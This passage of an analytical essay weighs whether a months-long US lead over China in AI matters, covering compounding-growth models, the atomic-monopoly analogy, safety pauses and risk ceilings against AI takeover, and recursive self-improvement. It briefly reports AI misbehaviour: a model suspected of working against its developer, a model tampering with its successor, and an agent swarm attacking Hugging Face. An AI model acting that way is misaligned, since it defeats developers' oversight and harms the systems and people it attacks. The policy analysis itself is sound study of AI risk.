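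Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones and said America would have a decisive advantage if compute and AGI were all that mattered. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies give many of their models away, and people have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which the company's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. Airbnb is an American company with access to the best models, and it chose one that was good enough, so for customer service at least, being some months behind did not matter.

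China's strength in physical uses of AI is easy to exaggerate. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan argued that China may be able to manufacture in larger numbers than the United States. But he also noted that Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving and that American companies make some of the best AI models for robots.

If use matters most, a partial shutdown does less harm than it seems to, because people can keep learning to use the current model. Hospitals and factories that need two years to reorganise around AI can carry on doing so.

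Alexander concedes that China's robots and drones would count for much less if American models became superintelligent while China's were still approaching that point. He thinks China's leaders follow their strategy because they don't really believe in superintelligence. They could be wrong, so their policy is weak evidence that a short lag is harmless.

### When early use compounds

Slow adoption would matter more if the countries that adopted AI first pulled steadily further ahead. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares part of the problem to the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in seconds becomes a growing gap in metres as cyclists reach a downhill stretch. Similarly, a fixed delay in adopting AI leaves a country's income further behind when economies are growing faster. In an economy growing 3% a year, a country three months behind has an income 0.7% below the leader's.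 At 30% a year, the shortfall is a little over 6%, which is a serious loss but hardly a defeat. These figures assume that the lag stays at three months.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models what happens if the lag changes. A decisive economic advantage is an early lead that keeps growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI. Wider use also brings in income, some of which pays for more hardware. Imitation by followers and market saturation counteract these effects.

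With plenty of hardware and rapid investment, the model reduces to two gaps. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the gap in quality would shrink by itself, and *d* the rate for the gap in use. Let *β* be how strongly wider use improves quality, and *ρ* how strongly better quality widens use. The gaps grow without limit if

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *d*.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The product of *β* and *ρ* (0.81) is greater than the product of the two rates (0.04), so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower. In another example, both gaps would shrink at 0.25 a year, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The first product (0.005) is now less than the second (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

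A lead of any length grows if the feedback is strong enough and fades if it is too weak. With strong enough feedback, a leader that stopped for three months and was still ahead on balance would still pull away, only later. If stopping put it behind, the same feedback could widen its rival's lead.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, drawing the strength of each effect at random, and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. He recorded how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

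| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In this model, who gets ahead matters more than by how many months. Even a three-month head start often leads to an enormous gap, which is evidence against the view that a few months never matter. But halving a head start from six months to three lowers the share of 100-fold gaps by only six or seven percentage points.

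The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, and nobody has useful data for many of the effects, so the percentages are not forecasts. He let the rate at which a gap in quality compounds vary from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five runs out of eight better AI was already making the leader's AI improve faster than the follower's. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under control, and it leaves out war and alliances.

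In a blog summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma stresses that AI use and hardware can decide the outcome even if countries' best models become equally good. This happened in only 82 of the model's 4,000 runs. In 80 of those, the leader spent its extra income on hardware and so could use AI more widely than the follower. The leader typically took about 14 years to get 100 times richer, compared with about 10 when better AI sped up AI progress, so the follower had longer to respond. When the follower reacted strongly, restricting the leader's technology and hardware once the income gap was fivefold, it avoided a 100-fold gap in 93% of the slower cases but only 12% of the others.

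Nuclear deterrence would also be less effective against compounding income. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A country can threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but it would be hard to credibly threaten it over a neighbour's growth rate. Outgrowing everyone else would take years, and the leader could pause for a few months and still succeed if the feedback was strong.

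### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, yet it did not subdue the Soviet Union.

One reason is that America had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy has published figures for the stockpile and its combined explosive power. Scott Sigmund Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the same years, and the difference is large enough to justify showing both series. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

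| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The bombs averaged 20 to 25 kilotons. America had no ballistic missiles to carry them, so bombers that were slow compared with the new jet fighters would have had to fly deep into Soviet territory. Thirteen bombs, or even 32, could have killed a great many people, but they probably could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union.

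America began mass-producing atomic bombs in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test, so it lost its monopoly just as it was acquiring a large arsenal. By 1952 it had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy. If the Soviet Union had needed three more years, it would have faced hundreds of American bombs with none of its own, a far more dangerous position. The case therefore does not rule out a decisive lead in nuclear weapons.

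American leaders also chose not to use what they had. Winter-Levy says they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He adds that overwhelming technological superiority does not always bring political control, since America lost in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite having it.

The Soviet Union had no bomb during America's nuclear monopoly, whereas a country a few months behind in AI would have systems nearly as good as the leader's. If a complete monopoly was not enough, a slight lead in quality seems even less likely to be. But a developer can copy a trained model as many times as its chips allow, while America needed years to build its bombs. A leader in AI could therefore use its advantage sooner, at least for hacking and other work that needs no factories.

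Progress could also be faster. At ten times the normal pace, a five-month lead would be equivalent to about four years, the length of America's nuclear monopoly. At a hundred times the pace, two weeks would be enough. The American precedent would suggest that even these leads are too short only if the AI leader took proportionally as long to turn its invention into a usable force and was as reluctant to attack as America was in the 1940s. A government that expected to lose its advantage within months might be less reluctant.

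## The view that a lead is a reserve to spend on safety

A leader that does not want to attack anyone can still use some of its lead to make its own systems safer, and it can stay in first place if it doesn't use too much. People who take this view care about the size of a lead mainly because it limits how long the leader can pause without being overtaken.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, before his 2026 essays, Amodei suggested that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making sure its systems were safe. He agreed that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed itself down, so he wanted to widen the lead first with export controls. He admitted that the plan might be futile. Aschenbrenner also wants America to have a "healthy lead", partly so that it has time for safety work.

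*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, has an ending in which a company uses its lead this way. The leading American company suspects its best model of working against it, while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In this "slowdown" ending, one of two, the company shuts that model down, returns to an older one and builds safer successors. The delay is possible partly because the government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give the company compute from other American companies. AI Futures Project still lists this as one possible way to control the pace of AI. A real company with a two-month lead could not count on getting such help in time.

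### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

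Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one. The models of the time could not deceive anyone or act for themselves to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they used that time for alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).

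He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access an employee has, and Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what its rivals do. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first.

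AI Futures Project estimates that a complete halt would let China catch up in about a year. If so, America doesn't seem to have a year or two in reserve. A partial slowdown could last longer, but America would probably need a bigger lead or China's cooperation to delay critical capabilities by two years. Amodei wants both. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and he supports chip export restrictions and stronger protection against theft and distillation.

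Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought measures the reserve in compute instead of months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, and that this gives it room to slow down. He expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the work, because each additional chip can run more AI researchers and workers.

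### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four options for what the American government could require of its own companies. The group would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on all frontier training, even of models meant only for internal use, with all compute going to outside customers. The government would choose when during takeoff to order the pause, and the group thinks the government could do so today with almost no preparation. This strict version would leave no compute for safety research. The group would like to exempt safety research, but it is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

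Another option is to let companies continue all their work but limit how they divide their compute. They might have to spend, say, at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore be using its own resources to help every competitor as well, so regulators would not need to decide which research counted as safety.

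A company may not want to run safety experiments on its best methods if it has to publish them. The group would start with a 5% share for safety and raise it if the rule worked. Auditors would also have to watch for ways around the customer share, such as a company having a customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. Most of the delay under this option would come while models were still relatively weak.

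The rule that research may use only models at least nine months old would restrict companies much less. They could go on training new models and selling access to them, but their own researchers would have to wait to use them. Compared with fixed shares of compute, this rule allows faster progress early in takeoff and slower progress later. It would be a small burden if takeoff is slow, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept it. The public would also get each new model before the company used it for research, which would give outsiders more time to react. Auditors would have to decide whether a given piece of AI work counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

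The group prefers a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit. The rule would not require any particular activity to stop, so a company could keep advancing while it had strong evidence that doing so was safe. It would also have a reason to choose an algorithm ten times less efficient if that made its models safer. The developer whose model tampered with its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model until good protections were in place. Most of the delay would come late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest.

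A risk ceiling depends heavily on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors to find little risk, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Rules about compute are cruder, but violations are easier to detect.

### From 75% to 40%

To illustrate the ceiling, AI Futures Project supposes that takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work, would last 18 months at full speed. It also supposes that assessors would put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%, and would expect the ceiling to reduce it to around 40% while America stayed ahead of China. These percentages are the group's judgements rather than measurements, and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

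With three companies at the frontier, the group calculates that each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month if takeoff still lasts 18 months. If slowing down stretched takeoff to 30 months, each would have to average about 0.6% to keep the total risk at 40%. The group concedes that even its target is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

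The group gives several reasons for thinking America could slow down alone. China might follow, since it also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, America could speed up again when China was about to overtake. Slowing down might even increase America's lead when it mattered most. China might steal superhuman AI almost immediately if American companies raced to build it with their present security, but might have to build its own if they slowed down and improved their security first. Still, the group thinks America could gain at most a year or so by itself, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

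### Early or late

AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in takeoff, because mistakes are more dangerous then and much more capable models can help with safety research. There is a little evidence that models can help. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem and two people, and it tested Anthropic's own models.

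Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of these proposals and got a different answer about timing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) ÷ 2ⁿ.

Here *h* is the danger of running a model at the current level of ability, *k* is the danger of each step up in ability, and *v* is how fast ability rises. The exponent *n* is the number of times safety research has halved the danger. Slowing down reduces *v*, but the developer eventually takes the same steps and spends longer running dangerous models along the way. To make the whole takeoff safer, the developer usually has to increase *n*.

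An early pause helps in this model because the system that the developer keeps running in the meantime is not yet very dangerous, and because whatever researchers learn protects every later system. In Gan's standard case, a 12-month pause works best at the very start of takeoff, when it reduces the risk of takeover from 75% to 15% if the developer moves its research compute to safety work. After about month 16, pausing adds more risk than it removes, because the developer is already running a very dangerous system and little of the takeoff is left to protect.

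This result assumes that findings about weak models apply fully to strong ones, and that strong models do not speed up safety research. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests he would doubt the first assumption, and AI Futures Project rejects the second in its case for late delay. Gan also tried relaxing each assumption.

| Speed of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early findings that still apply at the end | Best month to start a 12-month pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
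|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as fast | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as fast | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even with both assumptions relaxed, the best time is only halfway through takeoff, and waiting until then lowers the risk by just three percentage points. But Gan lets safety research speed up only threefold in these cases, while capabilities research speeds up tenfold. If stronger models sped up both equally, waiting would probably look better.

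What rivals could do with the time also matters. Progress in Gan's scenario starts slowly and then accelerates, so the first three months of takeoff cover about 4% of the range of ability and the last three cover half. If a rival follows the same path and the leader pauses for three months too long, the leader might hardly notice the gap near the start of takeoff, but near the end it could fall behind by half of everything gained during takeoff. Misjudging a late pause is therefore far more dangerous, even if a late pause is also more useful for safety.

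AI Futures Project also recognises that if thieves and imitators can easily get hold of a leader's models, it may be better to spend the extra time while those models are weak.

### If safety research achieves little

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan chose his standard value for this effect to reproduce AI Futures Project's judgements of 75% and 40%, so his results depend on those judgements and cannot confirm them. With that value, a month of research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later danger.

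How much a short stop lowers the risk depends heavily on what the developer does with its compute during the stop. Suppose it stops for three months at the start of takeoff and then continues at its old speed. If it moves its research compute to safety work, the risk falls from 75% to about 55%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, the risk falls only to about 71%, and even that depends on Gan's assumption that developers learn something about safety just from watching their models in use. A partial shutdown that only shifts compute to serving customers would therefore waste most of the delay.

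It is harder still to promise both a low risk and a short delay. Gan uses a risk ceiling of 1.6% a month for each of three companies. To stay under it, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, counting 18 months of normal takeoff and a 12-month lead over its rival. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's standard value, the developer cannot keep the risk under the ceiling without a delay longer than its lead.

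Gan found a schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the standard value. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then goes through takeoff at its original speed. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can match its old rate of progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The risk of takeover comes out at 8% or less. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without revenue. If the developer could be sure of the standard value, it could withhold less service, but customers would still lose about half of the first two years' service.

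Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, fixing the shares of compute would raise the chance of takeover by about 5 percentage points, and making researchers use old models would raise it by about 17. Both rules, which Gan set to cause a year of delay, would only keep the developer running dangerous systems for longer. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points, because the developer's compute would grow during the pause and the developer would then get through the dangerous levels more quickly. This assumes that going faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

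Zvi makes a less mathematical version of the complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out if they couldn't. If extra care cannot make these systems safe, using a lead to take more care only gains time.

### Misjudging the lead, or acting too late

A leader can spend more lead time than it has. If America halted for a year because it believed China needed that long to catch up, but China needed only eight months, America would end up four months behind. People who follow the subject closely disagree about the size of the lead. Zvi, for instance, thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests. Parrack considers the risk of accidentally losing the lead as one of the objections to slowing down.

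AI Futures Project answers that America can speed up again, but this works only if America notices in time that China is catching up. America would need to know how good China's unreleased models were and have companies able to resume frontier training quickly. It could probably recover if it noticed late early in takeoff, but near the end a delay of even a few weeks might be too long.

The slowdown might also start too late. The group is confident that America should slow down aggressively once AI can do nearly all the coding at AI companies, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. But it warns that by the time everyone agrees this has happened, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. The government might also change its mind before then. The group therefore wants companies to try moderate versions of the rules now, starting with a requirement to devote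 5–20% of compute to safety.

Gan's model shows how narrow the window for a useful pause could be. He considered a single 12-month pause in the case where safety research speeds up and early findings lose half their value. No starting date works under his standard ceiling on danger. Under a ceiling three times as high, the pause has to begin between month 13.5 and month 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers learn too little that still applies to the final models, and if it starts later, the danger has already exceeded the ceiling. That window is about ten weeks, slightly less than the eleven weeks METR's investigation at Anthropic took.

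Outside evaluators might shorten that delay by monitoring AI companies from the inside. But according to Zvi, companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless someone can enforce their findings.

### IFP's more cautious view

IFP doubts that the case for slowing down is strong enough yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow down was a good response. IFP finds evidence that companies are automating more and more of their research. It considers the other two claims plausible but hard to measure.

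IFP also notes conflicting evidence on whether automation has sped up progress so far. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If full automation only maintained the current rate of progress, the leader would have much less reason to give up part of its lead.

IFP therefore proposes conditional pacing. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, to protecting society against new AI abilities, or to putting existing AI to use. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A conditional rule barely slows companies while the danger remains hypothetical, but it needs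 someone to choose the right threshold and notice when a company crosses it, so the government could just as easily act too late.

IFP wants America to have a larger lead to spend on safety. It recommends tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, and better protection for American models against theft and distillation. It also wants the government to develop ways of verifying what AI companies and other countries are doing. IFP prefers measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Better protection against theft is one such measure, since it would help preserve the lead whether or not America ever slowed down.

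## Whether automated AI research enlarges a small lead

People who expect a lead of a few months to decide the race often assume that the lead will grow on its own once AI systems do the research, because a slightly better AI should improve itself slightly faster. Whether they are right depends partly on how one measures a lead.

If two developers' AI improves according to the same law, but one developer is *L* months behind, the leader's capability in month *t* is *A*(*t*) and the laggard's is *A*(*t* − *L*). The lag stays the same however fast both are moving, as it does for Kokotajlo's two cars, but the ratio between their capabilities on any given day can change a great deal.

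### Three kinds of growth

The usual way to model feedback is to make the speed of progress depend on current capability:

speed of progress = *k* × *A*^*p*.

Here *k* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. A lag of *L* months then always gives the same ratio of capabilities. For example, if capability doubles every four months, a developer three months ahead stays 1.7 times as capable as the one behind.

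If *p* is between 0 and 1, each improvement helps less than the last, and capability grows as a power of time. When *p* is one half, capability grows with the square of *t*, the time since the start, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (*t* ÷ (*t* − *L*))². This ratio falls towards 1 over time, so a three-month lag eventually has little effect on it.

If *p* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that in the equation, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. When *p* is 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. If the leader has *R* months left, the laggard has *R* + *L*, so the leader is (*R* + *L*) ÷ *R* times as capable, and this ratio rises without limit as *R* approaches zero. For other values of *p* above 1, the ratio is (*R* + *L*) ÷ *R* raised to the power 1 ÷ (*p* − 1).

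| Growth | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (*p* = ½) | 1.8 times after one year | 1.1 times after five years |
| Exponential (*p* = 1), doubling every four months | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Hyperbolic (*p* = 2) | 1.25 times with 12 months left | 4 times with one month left |

A developer that is two months ahead and stops for three months ends up one month behind in all three cases. In the hyperbolic case, the new leader would be only 1.08 times as capable as the developer that stopped with 12 months left, but twice as capable with one month left. So the same stop can be trivial or very serious, depending on how close both developers are to the steep part of the curve.

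These ratios depend on the scale. Measuring capability by the square of *A* would turn a 4-fold advantage into a 16-fold one, but the lag would still be three months. The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves roughly like a logarithm, so exponential growth should appear as a steady gain in points per year. The frontier's pace on the index rose in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, which looks more like exponential growth with one change of speed than the start of hyperbolic growth. But the compute behind the models was also growing, so the index does not show what feedback alone would do.

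### Why no real process reaches the limit

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. Growth must depart from the equation before the date when the equation predicts infinite capability. Capability may have a ceiling, in which case the hyperbola is only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

Ord, who works at Oxford University, puts more weight on what he calls generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. An AI has to find an improvement, and someone has to build it into a new system before that system can find the next one. Suppose faster chips let digital researchers work faster, so that the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, but only if rounds can become arbitrarily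 short. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is.

Training time is the most obvious limit on how short each round of AI improvement can be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten a round by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way. If every round took three months, a developer three months behind would be one round behind.

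A leader can keep pulling further ahead even if capability never becomes infinite. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability, the step-by-step version of the hyperbolic case with *p* = 2. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The leader's advantage over a rival one round behind grows from 2 times to 3, then 7, then 43. Ord expects that feedback strong enough to beat exponential growth would usually take this form. He warns that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

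The gap would also close again if progress flattened out, either because the loop could not get any shorter or because capability had reached a ceiling. The laggard would reach the same plateau *L* months later, and the ratio would fall back towards 1. A very large advantage might therefore last only about as long as the original lag.

### When compute keeps growing

So far, progress has depended only on capability. In practice it also depends on compute, which grows with the calendar whether or not a particular developer is making progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the two:

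speed of progress = *φ*(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*.

*F* is capability on a scale from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The start is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *φ*(*F*) is research productivity with a model of that capability, *K* is the developer's total compute, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent *ε* determines how much extra compute speeds up research.

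In Gan's standard case, research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff and *ε* is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, so if a fixed share of it goes to research, research capacity (the second factor in the equation) doubles every year. Takeoff again lasts 18 months at full speed. These values are also illustrative.

Because productivity depends only on capability and research capacity depends only on the date, one can treat takeoff as a fixed amount of work that a developer does at a rate that doubles every year. By month *t*, a developer that never stopped has done 2^(*t*/12) − 1 units of work. It finishes takeoff in 18 months, so the whole takeoff takes 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units.

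If a laggard has as much compute as the leader but starts takeoff three months later, it starts with 19% more research capacity than the leader did, because compute has grown in the meantime. It finishes 19.1 months after the leader started, so the lag shrinks from three months to 1.1. If compute did not grow, the lag would stay at three months.

The capability gap widens even though the lag falls by almost two-thirds. When the laggard starts, the leader has covered 4% of the range from 0 to 1, so the gap is 4 points. When the leader finishes, the laggard has covered 71%, so the gap is 29 points. By then, the leader's best model makes research about 1.9 times as productive as the laggard's does, up from 1.1 times when the laggard started. Whether the laggard is catching up therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in capability.

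### Stopping early and stopping late

The same equation shows what a stop costs. If a developer stops capability research in month *m* for *s* months while its compute keeps growing, it finishes in the month *T* for which

2^(*T*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^((*m* + *s*)/12) − 2^(*m*/12).

For a 12-month stop at the start, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83, and the developer finishes after 23.2 months instead of 18, a delay of 5.2 months. For the same stop in month 15, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 4.76 − 2.38 = 5.21, and the developer finishes after 28.6 months, a delay of 10.6 months. The delays in the table are calculated the same way from Gan's equation. They follow from his assumptions and have not been measured.

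| Month in which the stop begins | Delay from a three-month stop | Delay from a 12-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 9 | 1.8 months | 8.1 months |
| 12 | 2.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 15 | 2.6 months | 10.6 months |

The developer comes back from the stop with more chips and works faster than it otherwise would have at that stage of the work. The extra speed helps more after an early stop, when nearly all the work is still to come, than after a late one, when little is left.

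This also affects the race with the three-month laggard. If the leader stops for three months at the start, the two begin together in month 3 and finish together in month 19. If it begins a three-month stop in month 15, the laggard finishes about six weeks ahead of it, because the lag has by then shrunk to 1.3 months. This calculation leaves out copying from the leader, which would slow down while the leader was stopped.

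A developer in a partial shutdown might keep researching with an older model. If it used the model it had three months earlier and changed nothing else, its research would run 9% slower in month 3 of takeoff, but 37% slower in month 15. Because the same lag slows research more later in takeoff, the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule also becomes stricter.

How far a stop sets a developer back depends heavily on whether its compute keeps growing in the meantime. If compute stood still during the stop and then grew as before, a 12-month stop would set the developer back the full 12 months, whenever it began. A company that stops selling its best model might have less money for chips, and its rivals could buy the chips it had hoped to get. A partial shutdown that leaves commercial service running avoids some of this. Investors may matter more than customers, since most of what AI companies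 spend comes from outside investment rather than current sales. If investors took the stop as a sign that the company was losing the race, it could lose more compute than the lost sales alone would cause.

Gan's growth rate is plausible. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, or doubling about every seven months. Research speed might depend on compute more strongly than Gan assumes. A 12-month stop at the start would delay the finish by only 2.8 months if doubling research compute doubled research speed, but by close to 12 months if research speed hardly depended on compute.

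### How strong the feedback is

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, try to estimate whether fully automated research would speed itself up. Better AI provides more research labour, but the easiest improvements are found first, and the rest take more labour to find. The return to research effort measures the balance between these two effects. If it is above 1, progress speeds up; if it is 1, progress keeps a steady pace; if it is below 1, progress slows.

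They use figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

On their averaged figures, software quality first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. This corresponds to hyperbolic growth with *p* at about 1.4. A rival following the same path three months behind would start when the leader's software was 1.6 times as good as its own. By the time the leader was improving ten times as fast, its software would be about 11 times as good as the rival's. That gap would equal around 16 months of progress at today's pace,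 so the same three-month lag would matter about five times as much.

The estimates don't rule out the opposite result, because the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, where progress fades. One of these intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which may miss relevant work in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may have credited better software with some progress that came from more chips, which would make their estimates too high.

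The averaged figures also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord points out that the standard model assumes it less than doubles the speed, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If doubling the workforce exactly doubled the speed and the return to research effort stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but it would give a laggard or a government another half a year to react.

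Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at how strong the feedback is now, before full automation. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if staff and compute stopped growing. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable; and
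- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to extra research effort has historically been about 1. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch index. Research effort would therefore have to rise by roughly 15% for every point on the index.

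To estimate how much AI adds to engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period found no clear benefit, but Anthropic's staff more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is probably too high because the staff were judging their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

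There may have been a recent jump that the average over 16 points doesn't show. By the same arithmetic, the doubled gain that Anthropic's employees reported to METR in November would pass the 15% threshold if the old and new models were less than about five points apart, which is about four months of progress at the frontier. The newest self-reports are therefore close to the threshold. But an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast does not make research 12 times as fast, because much of research is waiting for experiments and deciding which ones to run.

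Feedback from automated AI research can speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips, even if it is too weak to sustain itself. In that case, a developer that stopped using its best model for research would slow down somewhat, but a rival would not get too far ahead to catch during the pause.

### What might hold it back

The most discussed bottleneck in automated AI research is the compute needed for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments and other work. Without enough compute to test their ideas, millions of automated researchers might achieve little more than thousands would.

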